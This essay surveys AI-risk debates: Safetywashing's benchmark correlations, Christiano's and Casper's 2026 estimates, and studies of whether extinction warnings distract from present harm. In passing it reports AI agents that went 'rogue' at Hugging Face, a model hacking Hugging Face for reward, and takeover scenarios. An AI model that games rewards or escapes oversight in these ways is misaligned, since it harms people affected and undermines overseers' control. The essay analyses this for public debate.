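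A safety case can also be wrong about an ordinary machine. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that its safety case had missed the dangers that caused the crash. The people who prepared the safety case had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a formality. An AI company that starts by assuming its last model was safe could easily make the same mistake.

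### Safety scores that rise with ability

Scores on safety benchmarks can improve just because models become more capable, which can be mistaken for safety work carrying over. To examine this, Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and co-authors of the 2024 study *Safetywashing* gave each of dozens of language models a single capability score, based on its results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then calculated how strongly scores on each safety benchmark correlated with the capability score.

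Scores on many safety benchmarks, including a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, rose closely with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, do no safety research, and report that its model had become safer. Scores on other benchmarks, such as some tests of bias and of resistance to deliberate attacks, did not rise reliably with capability. More capable models did reliably have more knowledge that would help someone build weapons, which made them more dangerous in that respect.

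A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate closely with general capability. If more capable models really do make fewer false statements, their users benefit, whatever caused the improvement. But a close correlation suggests that extra research on the problem would add little, because ordinary commercial progress is already solving it. Research money would probably achieve more on problems that stay the same or get worse as models become more capable.

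*Safetywashing* studied models that are now old, and the correlations it found may not hold for today's agents. *AgentDecept* and *DecepEval*, two newer tests of deception, show no simple trend, as they produced very different results even for the same model.

The essay *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that safety will not be solved without special effort, though it finds some truth in the idea that customers will pay for safety as they rely on AI for more important tasks. It also doubts that approaches with no sign of success on current models will succeed on future ones. Requiring such signs is reasonable for most methods, but it would rule out research on problems that appear only in more capable systems. Christiano defended ARC's theoretical approach in 2022 partly because he feared that some problems would be hard to study until shortly before they became catastrophic.

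### What Christiano says in 2026

In 2026 Christiano guessed that there was a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI would fail before AI became broadly superhuman, meaning that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of a system without the system taking over. He has returned to ARC as executive director and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the OpenAI Foundation has appointed him to the committee that oversees safety and security throughout OpenAI.

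On that estimate, existing methods are more likely than not to carry over in principle. Christiano still thinks AI might take over in many of those cases, because companies might apply the methods badly. He also thinks the step from present failures to a catastrophe may be short, because nothing conceptually surprising has to change between a model that hacks Hugging Face to get a reward and one that tries to take over a government.

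One reader objected that it makes little sense to ask whether today's methods will carry over when they don't align today's models. The reader thought most so-called alignment work consisted of rewarding vaguely good behaviour in training, and that recent security incidents had occurred at similar rates in all models, however much their developers had invested in alignment. Christiano replied that he counts such training, and simple monitoring of models in use, among existing methods. He and the reader disagree about how likely these methods are to help. If the reader is right about the incidents, companies have spent a lot on methods that have little effect even now, which would be a reason to doubt that they will work on stronger systems.

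ARC is working on an alternative in case existing methods fail. It wants to explain mechanically why a neural network behaves as it does in training, then use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere. Christiano compares this to physicists studying simulated billiard balls that keep gathering on one side of a table. They can eventually work out why and predict the result without running the simulation. Nobody can do this for a large language model's success rate on simple maths problems, but he thinks such models differ from billiard balls only in being more complicated. For the approach to work, finding the explanations must also be practical, and he gives that less than even odds.

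Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. Counting smaller benefits too, he estimates that its work over the next few years could reduce the risk of a takeover by about a fiftieth, for instance from 20 to 19.6 per cent. If the approach fails, he thinks ARC may well find out within a year.

Someone with a much lower p(doom) could still want to fund ARC's research. On the earlier cost-benefit calculation, removing a fiftieth of a 0.1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone in the United States would be worth about $48 billion. If Christiano has overestimated ARC's effect a hundredfold, the reduction would be worth about $480 million. The funder must still believe that AI has at least a small chance of causing such a catastrophe, because Christiano considers the case for the research much weaker if it is meant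 to cure ordinary reliability failures. They must also trust an estimate of ARC's effect that nobody can check in advance.

### What Casper says in 2026

Casper has changed his emphasis more than Christiano has. He told the podcaster Liron Shapira that his p(doom) is between 5 and 10 per cent, and that he would like to halt research on making superintelligent systems follow their creators' goals. He worries more about the companies and countries that control AI than about AI escaping control. He thinks making AI more obedient often increases the risk of misuse, sometimes by more than it reduces the risk of mistakes.

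He now thinks a lack of safety methods seldom causes the trouble. His examples are ChatGPT flattering users, xAI's chatbot Grok praising Hitler, and Grok complying with requests to undress people in photographs. He says researchers understood all three problems well enough by the end of 2023 to prevent them. For every catastrophe that surprises a careful developer, he expects 10 or 100 caused by people who ignored good practice or wanted to do harm.

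Casper's best example is image generation. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 with filtered training data, checks on users' requests, and bans for people who broke the rules. He has looked for evidence that any online community regularly used it to make sexual images of real people without their consent and found none. That August, another developer released Stable Diffusion, a similar model that anyone could download, trained on largely unfiltered data that included pornography. People built on it and its successors, and such images are now easy to make.

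DALL-E 2's safeguards worked, and developers could have used similar ones on later models, but many didn't. Casper therefore wants taxes, liability and other limits on AI companies, and would slow AI development tenfold if he could. His technical research concerns safeguards that still work after someone retrains a freely available model to remove them. Such safeguards would make it harder to produce sexual images of real people today and might later make it harder to misuse a far more dangerous model.

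Shapira, who puts the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at around 50 per cent, argued that people won't get a second chance with a superintelligence, much as Yudkowsky and Soares would. But Casper expects people to have time to correct most mistakes. If Shapira is right, success on weaker systems is the only evidence people will have that a method works before they have to rely on it.

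## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harm

Some critics object less to the existential-risk claim than to the effect of repeating it. They argue that attention to extinction reduces the attention or resources given to present harm. If they are right, people who want safer chatbots and fairer welfare software have a reason to oppose extinction warnings, even when the people who issue them also support work on present systems.

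The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harm can refer to what individuals worry about, what journalists cover, what funders pay for or what lawmakers do, and it may be true of only some of these. A newspaper reader can worry about both extinction and deepfakes, but a parliamentary committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them.

### The critics' case

The best-known version of this argument is an editorial that the journal *Nature* published in June 2023. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, reproduces the editorial's two main complaints. The editors argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating technology companies. They also complained that executives and technologists with similar backgrounds dominate the conversation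 about risk.

*Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, quotes the editorial's closing contrast between "fearmongering narratives" and discussion of "actual risks". That contrast assumes that extinction is not an actual risk. Few people would dismiss attention to extinction as a distraction if its chance were 10 per cent, but almost any attention would be too much if it were one in a billion. The dispute is therefore partly the familiar disagreement about probability.

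Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, make a more detailed case on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, which investigates the effects of automated systems. They take long-term risks seriously and accept that research on them could in theory help with present harm, but they think it fails to do so when longtermists multiply a small probability by a vast number of future people. Suppose 10 million billion people might live in the future. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then count for as much as saving ten million lives, more than any hospital could save. Nobody can put a comparable number on respect for human rights, so rights get little weight in the calculation.

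This is a serious objection to anyone who ranks every problem that way. It is much weaker against Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument, or against people like Nanda who fear extinction mainly because it would kill people alive today.

Coxon's resignation in September 2026 set off another round of criticism. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, writes that AI is already causing harm and that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. He thinks Coxon was right to accuse the leading companies of hubris, but doubts that their staff know much about the world outside their technical work, including how a war between people and machines would go.

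The science writer Philip Ball wants urgent laws against fraud, AI-generated child abuse images and political deepfakes. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) cites the policy researcher Jack Stilgoe, who says that extinction warnings may create a smokescreen, whether or not anyone intends it. Ball adds that these warnings can mislead people about who is responsible. Many reports said that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue" at Hugging Face, but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards and left the agents a route to the internet. Someone who pictures a runaway machine may not think to ask what the company did wrong. But some journalists did ask, and they reported the warnings OpenAI had missed.

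Emily Bender complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Ball quotes her in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* and similarly argues that reporters assume the people who build AI must know best what it will do. He thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate for years. The complaint about expertise is fair, but it applies equally to insiders who say AI is safe.

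### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Critics also charge that companies profit from warning about their own products. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Marcus believes that investors put in billions more each time someone says AI will kill everyone.

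Loi and colleagues explain why a company might find it convenient to discuss extinction. If AI stays under control, the company's profits are safe, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. Admitting to present harm is much more expensive because it can lead to lawsuits and fines.

A warning can be sincere and still help the company. Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said, and Coxon left before any of his shares vested. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, the writer finds the probability estimates baseless but also thinks it is too easy to reply that the insiders are just trying to scare people.

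Company documents for investors don't settle the matter either. The Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) mentions a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market flotation, in which the company reportedly warned that its work could pose "existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of a sales pitch, though an investor might still take it as a sign of how powerful the product is.

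Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction causes investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success attracted investors and made more people worry. They add that tobacco and energy companies have usually played down the dangers of their products. This comparison supports their argument less than it seems to, because a cigarette company that admitted its products were deadly would be admitting harm it had already done, whereas AI companies are mostly warning about systems they have yet to build.

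Warnings can also backfire on a company. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) responded to the recent reports by calling for aggressive regulation, and Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. Marcus's claim remains untested. To find out whether the warnings raise money on balance, someone would have to separate their effect on investors from the effect of new products released at about the same time.

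### What people worry about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction makes individuals less concerned about present harm. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced each sample for gender and political ideology.

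Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines with opening lines about existential threats from AI. Other groups read five about immediate dangers or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT rewrote them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

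The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. The p-value is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
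| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm went up, though mostly by amounts that could be due to chance. If the headlines had distracted people, their ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. People in every group also thought immediate harm was more likely than existential harm, and that AI was more capable of causing it.

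The exception is the second study, in which people rated the impact of immediate harm 0.42 points lower, about a twentieth of the scale, after reading about existential threats. The third study did not find the same drop. Based on its unadjusted p-value of 0.45, the true effect there was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. The second study, unlike the third, included Britons, and it asked each person about fewer outcomes, so the drop may have been real for some people or some questions.

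The experiments contradict the simple idea that hearing about extinction makes people stop caring about present harm. They can't show what happens after weeks of television coverage like that of September 2026, because each participant read five headlines once. The ratings also didn't make people choose between concerns. Someone can rate both deepfakes and extinction 9 out of 10 but have only one evening a week for campaigning. The first two studies also recorded rankings and support for a petition on responsible AI, which come closer to a real choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the separate ratings.

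In a University of Zurich statement, Emma Hoes was more careful than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, also limits the finding to individuals. It leaves open whether extinction warnings affect funding, regulation or which subjects the public debates.

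### What the news covers

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, examined English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into categories. An article could belong to several categories.

| Category | Share of articles |
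|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as job losses and election deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety risks, such as child abuse images | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

Extinction clearly did not dominate news about the dangers of AI in those years, which included the surge of warnings in the spring of 2023. The percentages are rough, because the team could read only about a quarter of the articles it had selected, partly because of paywalls, and the language model put about 15 per cent of a test sample in plainly wrong categories. But the gap between 7 and 51 per cent is too large for ordinary errors to reverse. An average over almost three years could still hide a few weeks in which extinction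 crowded out everything else.

The environmental figure fits the critics' case better. The Los Angeles Times columnist said extinction warnings obscure harms such as damage from data centres, and existential risks got almost four times as much coverage as environmental ones. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risks more than left-leaning ones did (9.1 per cent of articles compared with 6.8) and environmental risks less (0.7 compared with 2.4). These differences may reflect a trade-off, or the outlets' politics may explain both. Editors might also have neglected data centres even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

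Counting articles by category can also miss distraction within a category, because the total would not change if stories about extinction replaced stories about present failures. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study of six countries, put ordinary malfunctions and the loss of human control in the same category, which included about a fifth of the American articles. Within it, right-leaning outlets tended to write about AI annihilating humankind, while left-leaning ones tended to write about how easily people could get around ChatGPT's safeguards.

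In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, checked whether interest in present harm had fallen after the warnings that spring. He disclosed that he was closer to the people who worry about extinction. He found that people searched Google for well-known AI ethics researchers and organisations about as much as before, or more. The researchers also gained Twitter followers faster, with sudden jumps for Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Emily Bender. Journalists and readers may have wanted someone to answer the warnings.

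Grunewald also built a statistical model to separate interest in extinction from interest in AI generally. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3, and most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. He admitted that the model probably left out other causes, so these results are weak evidence. Searches for "copyright" are also a poor measure of concern about AI, because people look up the term for many other reasons.

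None of these figures covers the autumn of 2026, when, according to the Los Angeles Times, hardly a news site or cable show ignored the story. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) is more recent but came out in February. It sorts media reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. Shares must add up to 100 per cent, so one can rise only if another falls, even when journalists write more about both themes. A better test would count articles on a subject such as welfare software before and after Coxon's resignation and compare any change with the earlier trend. Until someone does this, the claim about recent coverage remains open.

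### Where the money goes

Loi and colleagues report that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to alignment-focused AI safety research. Marcus guesses that people who warn of doom have received close to a billion dollars in all, perhaps more. These are large sums for a small field, but they are not evidence that anyone working on present harm received less.

Money spent on extinction risk might otherwise have gone to something unrelated to AI. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, so its grants could have displaced funding for work on poverty or disease rather than AI ethics. Some alignment research, such as learning from human feedback, has also helped with present harm.

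Grunewald found that organisations focused on present harm were still raising money in 2023. The Ford and MacArthur foundations made major grants that year to the Algorithmic Justice League and two similar groups. In November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms, though they gave no timetable. Grunewald acknowledged that grants can take months to arrange, so a change in funders' priorities might not have shown up yet.

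It also matters whether critics are worried about the share of funding that goes to present harm or the amount, because the share can fall while the amount rises. Suppose funders spend $100 million a year on AI risks, 80 per cent of it on present harm. If extinction warnings raise the total to $150 million but lower that share to 60 per cent, spending on present harm rises from $80 million to $90 million.

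If total research funding is fixed, each dollar spent on extinction risk is a dollar less for research on present harms. Loi and colleagues worry that, within alignment research, work on extinction leaves too little for dangers such as chatbots that emotionally manipulate their users. Researchers' time is limited in the same way. Settling the question would require knowing what funders and researchers would have done without the warnings about extinction. Grant totals from 2025 and 2026 can't show that, so the claim about money is still open.

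### What lawmakers do

Politicians have also raised the concern about legislation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, including cyberattacks and disinformation.

In 2023 the evidence was mostly against the claim that talk of extinction draws attention from present harm. Grunewald noted that President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October after months of extinction warnings, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had said the same month that putting hypothetical harms first diverts resources and legislators' attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress from both parties also introduced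 bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. The order was the best example of a government dealing with both kinds of risk. President Trump later rescinded it, though not because of fear of extinction.

Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers argued that other national and international bodies were better placed to deal with present harm, but that division of labour is reasonable only if those bodies do the work.

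Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. This shows that bills on present harm could become law even when one on catastrophic risk did not. The vetoed bill may still have drawn attention from present harm, because legislators had already spent time passing it.

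Loi and colleagues describe a less visible route to influence, an Open Philanthropy fellowship that placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich became one of four senators who led the Senate's discussions on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. The example shows that people worried about extinction had access to an important office, but not what the senator would have done without it.

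The Los Angeles Times columnist says that politicians rushed to propose limits on AI research after Coxon's warning. Regulators and prosecutors were still acting on present harm two months after the warning. In October and November, several states sued OpenAI and regulators took further action against Waymo. Some of these cases were probably under way before September, and none of them is legislation. Nobody can yet say whether any bill on present harm failed because legislators were busy with extinction risk.

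### What would rescue the argument

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction claim as a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI. The second is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from present harm.

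They question whether some of the effects exist, and see little evidence that talk of extinction caused the others. The history of news coverage supports them on executives' influence in the debate. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study in which almost 60 per cent of British news articles on AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Companies were therefore prominent in the debate five years before *Nature* complained about it.

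The second premise is the weaker of the two, because it could be false even if all four effects were real. Extra investment might pay for work on both kinds of harm, and executives who talk about extinction might frighten politicians into regulating today's products as well. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may do little to prevent extinction. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI, but their objection to the second premise is sound regardless.

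Critics could defend a narrower version of the argument. They would need to identify a body with a fixed amount of time or money and show that what it gave to extinction would otherwise have gone to present harm. Suppose a committee holds 20 hearings a year and devotes six to extinction. If four of those would otherwise have been about farming or trade, extinction has displaced only two hearings on present harm. The loss would be smaller still if some of the six dealt with audits or legal liability, which are useful against both kinds of harm. Britain's summit had a limited agenda, so it meets the first condition, but the second is much harder to establish.

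### The reverse worry

People who fear extinction sometimes worry about the opposite, that emphasizing present harm makes AI look like an ordinary consumer problem and leads people to neglect the extreme risk. In the news figures, stories about societal risks were seven times as common as stories about existential ones. This could support the worry, but it doesn't show that coverage of societal risks reduced coverage of existential ones.

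Hoes and Gilardi's design could test whether talk of immediate dangers draws attention from extinction, because one group read only about those dangers. But the main article gives estimates only for the effect of the existential headlines, so it does not answer this question.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. They think people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and don't see how the danger relates to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they conclude that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, stressing present harm may reach people who would ignore a warning about extinction. But someone who becomes worried about losing a job to AI may want retraining or compensation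 rather than research on superintelligence.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues more generally that concern about one danger from AI usually adds to concern about others. The order of events in 2026 is consistent with this. Axios notes that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before the extinction debate became mainstream. That may have made them more willing to believe Coxon, though they might have listened to him anyway.

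Environmental policy is a rough comparison. Burning fossil fuels causes air pollution, which kills people now, and climate change, whose worst effects lie mostly in the future. Grunewald cites Santosh Harish, who studies air pollution and doesn't think climate change has distracted people from it. He says rich countries began to care about climate change once they had air pollution under control, and poor countries never stopped caring about air pollution. Concern about air pollution evidently didn't prevent concern about the larger harm of climate change. The comparison is limited, though, because scientists could measure warming as it happened, and nobody can do that for the risk of extinction from AI.
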